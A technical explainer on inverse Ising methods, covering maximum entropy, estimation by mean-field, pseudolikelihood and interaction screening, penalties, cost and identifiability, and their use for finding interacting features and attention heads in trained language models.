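# Inferring interactions among the units of trained neural networks with inverse Ising methods

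## What is the inverse Ising problem, and why pose it for a trained network?

The Ising model is a probability distribution over variables that each take one of two values, such as on and off. Physicists devised it in the 1920s to describe magnets, in which each atom points up or down and tends to align with or against its neighbours. The inverse Ising problem is to infer how strongly the variables act on one another from many recorded states of a system, whereas physicists ordinarily start with those strengths and work out how the whole magnet behaves. Neuroscientists have posed the inverse problem for groups of nerve cells since the 2000s, and in 2026 researchers began to pose it for the components of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. They hope to learn which components belong together from only a record of when each one is on.

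Take $N$ units, and write $s_i=+1$ when unit $i$ is on and $s_i=-1$ when it is off. The Ising model gives each joint state $s$ the probability

$$P(s)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j\Big).$$

The field $h_i$ sets how often unit $i$ is on, apart from the effect of its couplings, and a negative field favours off. A positive coupling $J_{ij}$ makes states in which units $i$ and $j$ agree more probable, and a negative one makes those states less probable. $Z$ is the sum of the exponential over all $2^N$ states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Inverse statistical problems* (Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg, 2017) points out that temperature would enter the model only as a factor multiplying the fields and couplings. It cannot be separated from them in any recording, so by convention they absorb it.

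The forward problem is to compute the average of each $s_i$ and of each product $s_is_j$ from known fields and couplings. The inverse problem is to find the fields and couplings that reproduce the averages measured from $B$ recorded samples. The $N$ fields and $N(N-1)/2$ couplings match the number of single-unit and pair averages. Ten units need 55 parameters to describe 1,024 states, and forty units need 820 for about a trillion states, far more than any recording could sample. Needing so few parameters is much of the method's appeal. The drawback is that changing one coupling generally shifts the correlations among many units, and a change in one measured correlation can shift many inferred couplings.

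Sign and coding conventions differ between papers, so it helps to check them before comparing published values. *Faster solutions of the inverse pairwise Ising problem* (Broderick, Dudík and colleagues, 2007) puts minus signs in front of both sums, so a positive coupling makes two units tend to take opposite values. Other researchers code "off" as 0 instead of $-1$, which multiplies every coupling by four and turns each field into $2h_i-2\sum_j J_{ij}$ without changing the distribution.

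### Why this formula

The usual justification for applying a formula for magnets to other data is the principle of maximum entropy. Infinitely many distributions share the same averages and pair averages, and the principle is to pick the least structured of them, meaning the one with the highest entropy. Entropy, $S=-\sum_s P(s)\ln P(s)$, is the average information an observer gains from learning which state occurred. Meshulam and Bialek (2024) explain in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* that any distribution with lower entropy would build in knowledge about the states that the measurements did not supply.

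The derivation is short. Write $m_i$ for the measured average of $s_i$ and $\chi_{ij}$ for the measured average of $s_is_j$. To maximise the entropy while holding these fixed, attach a multiplier to each constraint and maximise

$$-\sum_s P\ln P+\eta\Big[1-\sum_s P\Big]+\sum_i h_i\Big[\sum_s P s_i-m_i\Big]+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\Big[\sum_s P s_is_j-\chi_{ij}\Big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(s)$ to zero gives

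$$-\ln P(s)-1-\eta+\sum_i h_is_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j=0.$$

Solving for $P(s)$ gives the Ising formula, in which the constant $1+\eta$ is $\ln Z$. The fields and couplings are the multipliers, and their values are those that make the averages satisfy the constraints. Because entropy is a concave function of $P$ and the constraints are linear, this stationary point is the maximum.

In the same derivation, the averages the researcher chooses to match determine which terms appear in the model. Matching only single-unit averages gives a model without couplings, in which the units are independent. Matching pair averages adds the $J_{ij}$, and matching averages over triples would add terms in $s_is_js_k$. An Ising model therefore lacks three-unit terms because of the researcher's choice of averages, so their absence is not a finding about the system. Nguyen and colleagues stress that there is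 no reason in principle to ignore information in the data beyond pairs.

Researchers disagree about what justifies the maximum entropy principle. The physicist E. T. Jaynes and those who follow him treat it as a rule of sound reasoning in its own right. Aurell, Barbier and colleagues (2022), in *The mighty force*, note that it yields exactly the same parameters as maximum likelihood, the standard statistical practice of choosing the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. They think this is enough to explain why it works. On either view, the system need not be a magnet or anything else in thermal equilibrium. The fit describes how often each state occurs at a single moment, and many different dynamics could produce the same frequencies.

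### A coupling is not a correlation

If the inputs to the calculation are correlations, it may seem that the couplings only repeat them in other units. A chain of three units shows otherwise. Let all fields be zero, let $J_{12}=J_{23}=0.8$, and let $J_{13}=0$, so that units 1 and 3 have no link except through unit 2. Then

$$P(s)\propto\exp\big(0.8\,s_2s_1+0.8\,s_2s_3\big).$$

When $s_2$ is fixed at $+1$, the exponential splits into one factor for $s_1$ and another for $s_3$, so the two end units are independent, each with an average of $\tanh 0.8=0.664$. When $s_2$ is $-1$, both averages change sign. The correlation between neighbours is therefore 0.664, and the correlation between the two ends is $0.664^2=0.441$. The end units are substantially correlated even though their coupling is exactly zero, so a network drawn by joining correlated pairs would include a link that the model does not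 contain.

Running the calculation backwards removes the false link. In an Ising model of three units,

$$J_{13}=\frac14\ln\frac{P(+,+)\,P(-,-)}{P(+,-)\,P(-,+)},$$

where each probability refers to the states of units 1 and 3 while unit 2 stays fixed. With unit 2 on, both ends are on with probability 0.692 and both are off with probability 0.028, and each mixed state has probability 0.140. The fraction equals one and its logarithm is zero. But suppose nobody had recorded unit 2. The best two-unit model then needs a coupling of 0.473 between the ends to account for their correlation. A coupling is a statement about two units *given the other units in the model*, and it can change when the list of units changes.

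*Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), by Schneidman, Berry and colleagues, reports a similar chain among three cells from a salamander's retina, fitted as part of a group of ten. Cells A and B had a coupling of only $-0.02$, but their correlation was 0.11 because both had strong couplings (0.52 and 0.70) to cell C. A correlation can also hide a coupling. In another triple, two cells had a positive coupling of 0.13, but a third cell was coupled positively to one and negatively to the other, and the correlation between the first two was close to zero ($-0.005$).

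Correlations also depend on how often the units are on. Two units with zero fields and a coupling of 0.8 have a correlation of 0.664. When the fields are low enough that each unit is on in only one sample in a hundred, the same coupling produces a correlation of about 0.16. This matters for language models, where many units of interest are off nearly all the time.

### From gases to language models

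Broderick and colleagues trace the inverse problem back at least to 1959, when Keller and Zumino showed that measurements of how a gas behaves at different temperatures can determine the force between its molecules. Computer scientists worked on a version of it with Boltzmann machines, artificial networks whose couplings a learning rule adjusts until the network's averages and correlations match those of the data. In 1982, John Hopfield used the Ising formula in the forward direction to model the brain, choosing symmetric couplings so that a network would settle into stored patterns. Schneidman and colleagues instead inferred the couplings from recorded cells, and found that pairwise models described small groups surprisingly well. Biologists applied the same idea to proteins, treating positions along the amino-acid chain as the units, and called it "direct coupling analysis".

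In 2026, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues extended inverse Ising methods to language models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, fitting couplings to learned features of Llama 3.1-8B. Xu (2026) then adapted their method to attention heads in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*.

The reason for using this method is less obvious for a trained network than for living neurons. Neuroscientists infer couplings partly because the wiring of a living retina is mostly hidden. In a trained network, researchers can read every weight directly and switch off any component.

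One reason to infer interactions instead of reading them from the weights is that the weights connect individual neurons, while a learned feature is a pattern across many neurons. The route from one feature to a later one can also run through several layers and vary with the input. Another reason is the number of tests needed to measure interactions directly. A model with 256 attention heads has 32,640 pairs to test by switching heads off, and 30,000 features make about 450 million pairs. One recorded batch of text supplies statistics for all pairs at once.

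Bhalla and colleagues also argue that a concept with a continuous range, such as temperature or the days of the week, is often spread over several features, none of which makes full sense alone, so the task is to find the group. Counting how often features are on together works badly for this, because features that are nearly always on dominate the counts and because some concepts tend to occur together in text. An Ising fit deals with the always-on features, because the fields absorb their high rates. It is less clear that it deals with concepts that share a topic, because conditioning on the other units accounts only for the information those units carry, which may not include the text's topic.

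### What the units are, and when they are on

The obvious unit is the neuron, a single number that the network computes from a weighted sum of earlier numbers. Neurons in language models are awkward to interpret, though, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Hence the interest in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. From an activation vector $x$ it computes a code $z$, and from the code it rebuilds the vector:

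$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=\sum_f z_f\,d_f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each $d_f$ is a fixed direction, one entry in a large dictionary, and $z_f\ge 0$ measures how strongly feature $f$ is present. Training pushes $\hat x$ towards $x$. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a code with fewer dimensions. An SAE's code may be larger than the input, but only a small fraction of its entries can be nonzero at once (*Position*, 2025). For example, TopK autoencoders enforce this by keeping the $k$ largest entries and setting the rest to zero, while JumpReLU autoencoders zero any entry below a threshold learned separately for each feature. In the autoencoders used in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), hundreds of features are active at a time out of tens of thousands or more. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one recognisable thing, which they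 can check by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Attention heads are a different kind of unit. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a head is the component that carries information from one token's position to another's. For each position, it computes a set of positive attention weights, summing to one, over that position and the earlier ones. These weights determine how much the head takes from each position. When a token has occurred before, a well-known kind of head called an induction head puts its weight on the token that followed the earlier occurrence, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) measures this tendency by feeding a model the same 1,000 tokens twice and averaging the weight on the correct position.

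All these quantities are continuous, but each unit in an Ising model is either on or off. Converting them, which is called binarisation, requires a threshold, and choosing it is a modelling decision. Recordings of biological neurons require a similar choice. Schneidman and colleagues counted a cell as on if it fired within a window of 20 milliseconds, and a different window would have produced different data. For SAE features, zero is a natural threshold. Bhalla and colleagues set $s_i=+1$ whenever $z_i>0$, which records that a feature is present but discards its strength.

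An attention head has no natural zero, since its weights always sum to one. Xu first reduces each head to one number per example, the largest attention weight it places on any single token, and then splits that number at the head's own median. Each head is therefore on in half the examples. Because all the averages are zero, the maximum entropy fit has zero fields and is described by its couplings alone. A head counts as on when its attention is more narrowly focused than is usual for that head. A head that concentrates on the first token in one example and on the preceding token in the next is on in both, although it may be serving quite different functions.

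### Three meanings of "interaction"

Papers in this area call couplings "interactions", or sometimes "direct interactions", as Bhalla and colleagues do. The word has three separate meanings, and much of the difficulty in judging the method comes from switching between them.

A **statistical coupling** is the $J_{ij}$ of the fitted model. It describes which states of two units tend to occur together across a particular set of inputs, with the other modelled units held fixed. It has no direction, so $J_{ij} = J_{ji}$. Meshulam and Bialek attribute this symmetry to the data, because the correlation of A with B at one moment is the same as the correlation of B with A. They warn that there is no reason to interpret couplings as real connections between cells.

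A **weight or path** is part of the network's construction. It runs from earlier layers to later ones and exists whether or not any text passes through the network. An Ising model can also be built from weights. Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, copied the weights of a feed-forward network into the couplings of an Ising model, dropped their direction, and used states sampled from that model to distinguish trained networks from random ones. The model uses the formula above, but Li did not solve an inverse problem or fit anything to the network's activations. Couplings copied from weights and couplings inferred from activations are different quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to agree.

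The **effect of an intervention** is what changes when someone alters a unit and runs the network again. The most common intervention is ablation, in which the researcher sets a component's output to zero or to its average value and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. This measurement needs a comparison because removing almost any set of components may worsen the predictions. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses a map built from the weights to group attention heads, then ablates these groups and random sets of heads for comparison. In Pythia-2.8B, one group held 443 of the 1,024 heads, so the remaining heads could not supply a control set with the same number in each layer.

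Two units can have a strong coupling even when neither influences the other. Two heads in the same layer take the same input and work in parallel, so within a single pass neither can affect the other at that layer, and ablating one leaves the other's attention weights at that token unchanged. Yet Xu found a group of five heads in the first layer of the model OLMo 1B in which every pair had a positive coupling. Features from a single SAE can also be coupled without influencing one another, since the SAE computes all of them from one activation vector.

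The units may still work together to affect later computation, which is usually what researchers care about. Xu gives three possible explanations for a group of heads that are active together. The heads may jointly carry out a function, which removing them would damage. They may merely respond to a common cause, such as a feature of the input, and add little to the output. Or they may all contribute a similar bias that the rest of the network compensates for, in which case removing them might even help. The couplings could look alike in all three cases, so Xu uses them only to propose a group and relies on ablation to tell which case holds.

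## How are couplings estimated from recorded activations?

Maximum likelihood gives the benchmark estimates of the fields and couplings. A computer can calculate these estimates almost instantly for ten units, but it cannot calculate them exactly for a model with 256 attention heads. Most of the methods researchers use are designed to avoid this exact calculation.

### The likelihood and its gradient

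If the $B$ samples are independent, the logarithm of their joint probability, divided by $B$, is

$$L(J,h)=\sum_i h_i\langle s_i\rangle_{\text{data}}+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\langle s_is_j\rangle_{\text{data}}-\ln Z(J,h),$$

where $\langle\cdot\rangle_{\text{data}}$ is an average over the recorded samples. The derivative of $\ln Z$ with respect to $J_{ij}$ is the average of $s_is_j$ under the model, so the gradient is a difference between two averages:

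$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}=\langle s_i\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle s_i\rangle_{\text{model}},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial J_{ij}}=\langle s_is_j\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle s_is_j\rangle_{\text{model}}.$$

If two units agree more often in the recording than in the model, raising their coupling increases the log-likelihood $L$. At the maximum of $L$, each pair of units agrees as often in the model as in the recording. Nguyen and colleagues show that $L$ is concave in the fields and couplings, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum.

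Computing the data averages takes one pass through the recording. The model averages are harder to compute because each is a sum over all $2^N$ states. Twenty units have about a million states, which is manageable, but 256 units have about $10^{77}$. The search must also recompute the model averages each time it changes the parameters, so exact fitting is practical only up to a few tens of units.

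### Boltzmann learning

Boltzmann learning keeps the gradient but estimates the model averages by simulation. It starts from trial values, such as all couplings at zero. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one unit at a time and switches it on with probability $1/(1+e^{-2(h_i+\sum_j J_{ij}s_j)})$, and after many such updates the simulated states occur about as often as the model says they should. The algorithm compares their averages with the data averages, changes each coupling by

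$$\Delta J_{ij}=\eta\big[\langle s_is_j\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle s_is_j\rangle_{\text{simulated}}\big],$$

does the same for the fields, and simulates again. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the steps.

With enough simulation, the estimated couplings come as close as needed to the maximum-likelihood values, but this can take a lot of computation. *Statistical physics of pairwise probability models* (Roudi, Aurell and Hertz, 2009) used 60,000 gradient steps with 40,000 Monte Carlo steps in each, or 2.4 billion Monte Carlo steps in all, to get reliable reference values for groups of 40 and 100 simulated neurons. Strong couplings require even longer runs, because the simulated network settles into one family of states and rarely crosses to another, so a run that is too short gives the wrong averages.

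### Mean-field estimates

Mean-field methods avoid simulation by approximating how the units affect one another. Write $m_i$ for the average of $s_i$ and $C_{ij}=\langle s_is_j\rangle-m_im_j$ for the covariance. The naive version replaces the fluctuating influence of the other units on unit $i$ with its average:

$$\operatorname{artanh} m_i=h_i+\sum_{j\ne i} J_{ij}m_j.$$

Differentiating with respect to $m_j$ shows that $\partial h_i/\partial m_j=-J_{ij}$. In any Ising model, though, a small increase in $h_j$ raises $m_i$ by $C_{ij}$ times that increase, so the matrix of the derivatives $\partial h_i/\partial m_j$ must be the inverse of $C$. Putting the two facts together gives

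$$J^{\text{MF}}_{ij}=-(C^{-1})_{ij}\qquad(i\ne j).$$

Estimating the couplings therefore takes one matrix inversion, and the first equation then gives the fields. Lokhov, Vuffray and colleagues (2016) point out in *Optimal structure and parameter learning of Ising models* that a closely related expression arises for variables with a joint Gaussian distribution. In effect, naive mean-field treats on/off units as if they were Gaussian.

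Two refinements are common. A unit influences its neighbours, which influence it in return, and naive mean-field counts this echo as if it came from outside. The TAP correction, which Thouless, Anderson and Palmer proposed in 1977, removes the echo to leading order. The couplings then solve

$$(C^{-1})_{ij}=-J_{ij}-2J_{ij}^2m_im_j.$$

The extra term disappears when the averages $m_i$ are zero. Splitting each attention head at its median, as Xu did, makes these averages zero, so TAP gives the same couplings as the naive formula.

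The Bethe approximation retains a correlation for every coupled pair as well as an average for every unit. It is exact when the couplings form a tree, meaning a network without closed loops. With zero averages its formula is short:

$$J^{\text{Bethe}}_{ij}=-\tfrac12\operatorname{arsinh}\!\big[2(C^{-1})_{ij}\big].$$

### Pseudolikelihood, one regression at a time

The most widely used way round the $2^N$ sum comes from the statistician Julian Besag, who introduced it in the 1970s for spatial data. Hold every unit except $i$ fixed and compare the probabilities that unit $i$ is on and off. $Z$ cancels from the ratio, and so does every term that does not involve unit $i$:

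$$\ln\frac{P(s_i=+1\mid\text{rest})}{P(s_i=-1\mid\text{rest})}=2h_i+\sum_{j\ne i}2J_{ij}s_j.$$

This is the equation of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes/no outcome from a weighted sum of predictors. The factor of 2 appears because $s_i$ changes by 2 when it goes from $-1$ to $+1$. Barber and Drton (2014), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection with Bayesian information criteria*, write the relation as $\beta_{ij}=2J_{ij}$, where $\beta_{ij}$ is the regression coefficient. The factor is easy to get wrong because the coefficient becomes $4J_{ij}$ when the predictors are coded 0 and 1.

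The procedure is then:

1. Take one unit as the outcome and the other $N-1$ units as predictors.
2. Fit a logistic regression to all $B$ samples.
3. Halve the intercept to get $h_i$, and halve the coefficients to get the couplings $J_{ij}$ of that unit.
4. Do the same for every other unit, and average the two estimates that each pair now has.

Step 4 is necessary because the regression for unit $i$ and the regression for unit $j$ give slightly different values of what should be one number. A researcher can also force the two to be equal and fit all the regressions together, but this turns $N$ separate problems into one problem with $N(N+1)/2$ unknowns. Barber and Drton cite experiments by Höfling and Tibshirani in which fitting the units separately lost little accuracy in finding which pairs are coupled. (A large gap between the two estimates is a warning sign. Agreement proves less, since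 both come from the same samples.)

With unlimited data from an Ising model, this procedure recovers the true couplings exactly. To see why, group the samples by the state of every unit except $i$. Within each group, the average of $s_i$ approaches $\tanh(h_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}s_j)$ at the true parameters. The gradient of the regression's log-likelihood is proportional to

$$\Big\langle s_j\Big[s_i-\tanh\Big(h_i+\sum_{k\ne i}J_{ik}s_k\Big)\Big]\Big\rangle_{\text{data}},$$

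which is therefore zero group by group. The log-likelihood of a logistic regression is concave, so the point where its gradient vanishes is the maximum.

The full likelihood depends on the recording only through single-unit and pair averages, so in principle nothing else in the data can help estimate the couplings. Pseudolikelihood nevertheless uses the complete recorded states, which makes it faster to compute because an average over $B$ samples replaces a sum over $2^{N-1}$ states.

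With limited data the method is no longer exact. *Learning of Statistical Field Theories* (2025) gives the usual scaling of the error with the number of samples $B$, $1/\sqrt B$, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The estimates can also be biased. Abbara, Kabashima and colleagues found in *Learning performance in inverse Ising problems with sparse teacher couplings* (2020) that they tend to exaggerate the size of couplings that exist.

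Nobody thinks that an Ising model generates a language model's activations, so it matters how the fitting methods behave on data from other kinds of model. Aurell and Ekeberg (2011), in *Inverse Ising inference using all the data*, generated a million samples from ten-unit systems with three-way interactions, and fitted pairwise couplings by both pseudolikelihood and Boltzmann learning. The two sets of estimates were very similar, even when the true system had no pairwise couplings. Pseudolikelihood thus came close to the pairwise maximum entropy model, which is the best a pairwise fit can do. This result does not show whether that model's couplings can be meaningfully interpreted.

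Aurell and Ekeberg also raised the fields until most units were nearly always in one state. With strong couplings and strong fields, over 90% of the fits still had small errors, but a few were off by a factor of a hundred or more. In those fits, some unit had hardly ever changed state, and its parameters had started to grow towards infinity. Most of the other parameters were still about right. This test is the closest to the case of sparse autoencoder features, which are off nearly all the time.

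The samples must also represent the system's whole range of behaviour. Bae, Bocchi and colleagues warn in *Learning and Testing Inverse Statistical Problems For Interacting Systems Undergoing Phase Transition* (2025) that when a system's states fall into separate clusters, a recording that covers only some of them will make the fit badly wrong. For a language model, the practical risk is presumably that the batch of text is too uniform.

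### The same data by both methods

The chain of three units from the previous section is a convenient test because its couplings are known to be 0.8 between neighbours and zero between the ends. Suppose 1,000 samples fall in almost exactly the expected proportions. All three units are on in 346 samples and all are off in another 346. Only unit 1 differs from the other two in 140 samples, only unit 3 in 140, and only the middle unit in 28. Each of the last three groups splits evenly between a state and its opposite.

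The mean-field estimate uses the averages, which are zero, and the covariances, which are 0.664 between neighbours and 0.440 between the two ends. The inverse covariance matrix has entries of $-1.190$ for neighbours and $0.003$ for the ends. The estimated couplings are the negatives of these entries, 1.190 and $-0.003$.

For pseudolikelihood, we first treat unit 1 as the outcome of a regression on units 2 and 3. When units 2 and 3 are both on, unit 1 is on in 346 samples and off in 70, which gives log-odds of $\ln(346/70)=1.598$. When unit 2 is on and unit 3 is off, the counts are 70 and 14, and the log-odds are $\ln 5=1.609$, so the state of unit 3 makes almost no difference. The coefficient for unit 2 is half the sum of the two log-odds, 1.604, and the coefficient for unit 3 is half their difference, $-0.006$. Halving these coefficients gives couplings of 0.802 and $-0.003$. The regression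 for unit 2 also gives 0.802 for its coupling with unit 1, so averaging the two estimates changes nothing here.

| | True value | Naive mean-field and TAP | Bethe | Pseudolikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.8 | 1.190 | 0.801 | 0.802 |
| The two ends | 0 | −0.003 | −0.003 | −0.003 |

All the methods correctly infer that the two ends of the chain are not coupled. Naive mean-field overestimates the real couplings by almost half, and more data would not help because the error comes from the formula. Bethe does well because a chain is a tree, meaning it has no loops. Adding a third coupling of 0.8 between the ends turns the chain into a loop. With unlimited data, Bethe then gives 1.09 for each pair and naive mean-field gives 2.17, while pseudolikelihood still gives 0.8.

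Larger tests show the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues drew 15,000 samples from a fully connected system of 20 units with random couplings of typical size 0.3. Naive mean-field overestimated the large couplings, TAP and Bethe corrected most of the error, and pseudolikelihood was almost indistinguishable from exact maximum likelihood. With 64 units and stronger couplings, more samples reduced the error for pseudolikelihood but not for the mean-field methods. One reason is that a strongly coupled system can have several clusters of states, each with its own averages, while a mean-field equation describes only one cluster at a time.

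Roudi and colleagues compared the couplings from naive mean-field with those from their long Boltzmann runs. The two agreed reasonably well only for the smaller group of 40 neurons and the shortest time window, 2 milliseconds, and the agreement worsened with larger groups and with longer windows.

Bachschmid-Romano and Opper (2017), in *A statistical physics approach to learning curves for the Inverse Ising problem*, studied large networks in which every unit has many weak couplings. They found that when the samples greatly outnumber the units, a simple mean-field estimator is as accurate as any method that fits one unit at a time. Since nobody knows in advance whether the couplings are weak, it is sensible to use mean-field for a quick first estimate and then confirm or correct it with pseudolikelihood.

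### Penalties, and how large to make them

A regression with hundreds of predictors gives a small nonzero coupling to almost every pair, if only from noise. A penalty on the size of the couplings counteracts this. The L1 penalty subtracts $\lambda\sum_{j}|J_{ij}|$ from the average log-likelihood of unit $i$, and the L2 penalty subtracts $\lambda\sum_{j}J_{ij}^2$. The L1 penalty grows by $\lambda$ per unit of coupling however small the coupling is, so a coupling stays at exactly zero unless moving it raises the average log-likelihood faster than that. The L2 penalty is almost flat near zero, so it shrinks couplings without removing them.

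An L1 penalty suits a sparse network, in which each unit has few real partners. Bae and colleagues recommend it more broadly. They argue that, when well tuned, it also works on dense networks, while L2 leaves small false couplings in sparse ones. In Bayesian terms, both penalties correspond to a prior belief that couplings are small.

Penalising the couplings biases their estimates towards zero. To correct this, Lokhov and colleagues fit with an L1 penalty, set every coupling weaker than a cut-off to zero, and then refit the remaining couplings without a penalty. With enough samples, a gap appears between a cluster of estimates near zero and the rest, and they place the cut-off there. They proved that, with a cut-off, penalised pseudolikelihood recovers the network of any Ising model given enough samples. Researchers had believed that the method fails when couplings are strong, but Lokhov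 and colleagues think earlier tests went wrong by strengthening the couplings without adding samples.

That leaves the size of $\lambda$. If it is too small, noise gets through, and if it is too large, real couplings disappear. In simulations with several network shapes, Lokhov and colleagues found that

$$\lambda=c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N^2/\varepsilon)}{B}}$$

worked well for pseudolikelihood with $c\approx0.2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable chance of getting the network wrong. For 256 heads, 10,000 samples and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this gives $\lambda\approx0.0075$. Another option is cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that best predicts samples left out of the fit.

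The extended Bayesian information criterion makes the choice by scoring sets of partners. For unit $i$ and a candidate set $A$ with $|A|$ members, the score is

$$\text{BIC}_\gamma(A)=-2\ln \mathcal L(A)+|A|\,(\ln B+2\gamma\ln N),$$

where $\mathcal L(A)$ is the highest likelihood that a regression of unit $i$ on the members of $A$ can reach. Lower is better. In practice a researcher fits the L1 regression at many values of $\lambda$, notes which couplings are nonzero at each, and keeps the set with the lowest score. *Bayesian model choice and information criteria in sparse generalized linear models* (2011) gives conditions under which choosing $\lambda$ in this way finds the right network as the data grow.

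With $\gamma=0$ the score is the ordinary Bayesian information criterion, which accepts too many partners when there are many candidates. The number of possible sets of $k$ partners grows roughly as $N^k$, and some of them will fit well by chance. The term with $\gamma$ adds a penalty to offset this. With 256 heads and 10,000 samples, a new partner must raise the log-likelihood by 4.6 under the ordinary criterion and by about 10.2 when $\gamma=1$. Barber and Drton argue that $\gamma$ should be roughly twice as large for a whole network as for a single regression, because the number of possible networks with $k$ links grows as $N^{2k}$.

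They prove that the criterion finds the right network with high probability once $B$ exceeds a constant times $q^3\ln N$, where $q$ is the largest number of partners a unit can have. Their Ising model has no fields, however, so it fits heads split at their medians much better than features that are off 99% of the time.

### Interaction screening

Pseudolikelihood has one main rival among methods that fit a unit at a time. Vuffray, Misra and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Screening*, proposed choosing the parameters of unit $i$ to minimise

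$$S_i=\Big\langle\exp\Big(-h_is_i-\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}s_is_j\Big)\Big\rangle_{\text{data}}.$$

The exponential in $S_i$ is the inverse of the factor through which unit $i$ enters the Ising formula. At the true parameters the two cancel, so the weighted distribution does not depend on $s_i$. Under this weighting, unit $i$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ whatever the states of the other units, which is what "screening" refers to. The derivative of $S_i$ with respect to $J_{ij}$ is minus the weighted average of $s_is_j$. This average is zero at the true parameters, because flipping $s_i$ reverses the sign of $s_is_j$ without changing the state's weight. $S_i$ is convex, so the true parameters minimize it when data are unlimited.

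Lokhov and colleagues minimise $\ln S_i$ plus an L1 penalty, a variant they call logRISE. The logarithm changes the estimate only when the penalty is present, in which case it makes the method more numerically stable and, in hard cases, reduces the number of samples needed. In one demonstration with 25 units, each coupled to four others on average, 5,000 samples were enough to recover the network correctly in all 45 trials.

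They compared logRISE with pseudolikelihood on five kinds of simulated network, applying the cut-off to both methods. The two needed similar numbers of samples on four of the networks, but logRISE needed far fewer on the fifth, a grid of strong positive couplings with one weak negative link. They also tested the methods on 500,000 samples from a D-Wave quantum annealer, a machine built to produce low-energy states of an Ising model. They had programmed couplings among 62 of its elements, so they knew which pairs should be linked. A cut-off could separate every real link from every absent one in the logRISE estimates, but not in the pseudolikelihood estimates. A mean-field estimate made very many errors.

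The advantage is real but modest, and logistic regression has the practical merit that every statistics package includes it.

### What each method costs as the number of units grows

The table gives the approximate number of basic operations. The last column is for 256 heads and 10,000 samples. For Boltzmann learning, it is also based on the simulation lengths that Roudi and colleagues used, with one unit updated per Monte Carlo step.

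| Method | How the work grows | For 256 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood | $2^N$ states at every gradient step | $10^{77}$ states per step |
| Boltzmann learning | gradient steps × simulated updates × $N$ | $6\times10^{11}$ |
| Naive mean-field, TAP, Bethe | $BN^2$ for the covariances, then $N^3$ for the inverse | $7\times10^{8}$ |
| Pseudolikelihood, interaction screening | $BN^2$ for every pass through the data | $7\times10^{8}$ per pass |

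Pseudolikelihood typically needs tens or hundreds of passes, but the regressions are independent and can run in parallel. In 2011, Aurell and Ekeberg needed hours on one core of a home computer to fit 64 units to 100 million samples. Nearly all of that time went to computing second derivatives, which raise the total work to $BN^3$. Methods that use only first derivatives avoid this, and computers are much faster now, so the growth rates are a better guide to running time than those hours.

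For 30,000 features and a million tokens, one pass takes about $10^{15}$ operations, which is a lot but feasible on the hardware that runs language models. Sparsity reduces the work when features are coded as 0 and 1, because only active features contribute to the sums. If 300 are active at a time, the number of operations falls by a factor of about a hundred.

The number of samples needed is a separate cost. For sparse networks, Lokhov and colleagues give it as

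$$B\propto\frac{e^{cg}\ln N}{\alpha^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the weakest coupling worth finding, and $g$ is the strongest coupling times the largest number of partners, plus the largest field. The number of units hardly matters: going from 256 to 30,000 does not even double the requirement. Strength matters enormously. In the hardest simulated cases $c$ was about 5.2 for pseudolikelihood and 3.8 for logRISE, so raising $g$ by one multiplied the samples needed by about 180 and 45 respectively.

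The three-unit example shows where the exponential comes from. With strong positive couplings, the units are nearly always all on or all off in both a chain and a closed loop, so only the rare mixed states distinguish the two. Fields also add to $g$. A feature that is on in 1% of samples has a field of about $-2.3$ even if it has no couplings.

For the number of samples needed to grow slowly with $N$, each unit must also have few partners. If every unit is coupled to many others, Lokhov and colleagues expect that number to grow as a power of $N$, and the couplings lack the sparsity that an L1 penalty relies on.

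## When do the data fix the couplings uniquely?

The methods above produce a value for every coupling, whether or not the data determine those values uniquely. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. The couplings of an Ising model are identifiable when the pairwise formula is right and all $2^N$ states have positive probability. The second condition fails for some sparse autoencoders used on language models, because they rule out nearly all states by design.

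### Why there is only one answer when every state can occur

Suppose we change each field by $u_i$ and each coupling by $v_{ij}$. The exponent in the Ising formula then changes by

$$E(s)=\sum_iu_is_i+\sum_{i<j}v_{ij}s_is_j.$$

Nguyen and colleagues show that the second derivative of the log-likelihood in this direction is minus the variance of $E$ under the model. This variance is zero only if $E$ takes the same value in every state with nonzero probability. When the fields and couplings are finite, all $2^N$ states have nonzero probability, and $E$ is constant over all of them only if every $u_i$ and $v_{ij}$ is zero. The log-likelihood therefore curves downwards in every direction (it is strictly concave), so it has at most one maximum.

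The likelihood may have no maximum, because it can keep rising as some parameters go to infinity. But with unlimited data from an Ising model with finite parameters, the maximum exists and lies at the true parameter values.

Under the same conditions, a coupling of zero has an exact meaning. Hold all units except $i$ and $j$ fixed. What remains of the formula is

$$P(s_i,s_j\mid\text{rest})\propto\exp\big(J_{ij}s_is_j+f_is_i+f_js_j\big),$$

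where $f_i$ and $f_j$ depend only on the other units. This splits into one factor for $s_i$ and another for $s_j$ exactly when $J_{ij}=0$. Two units therefore have no coupling if and only if they are independent given all the rest. Bhalla and colleagues rest their use of the Ising model on this theorem, which they credit to Besag (1974), and they state the condition that every state has positive probability.

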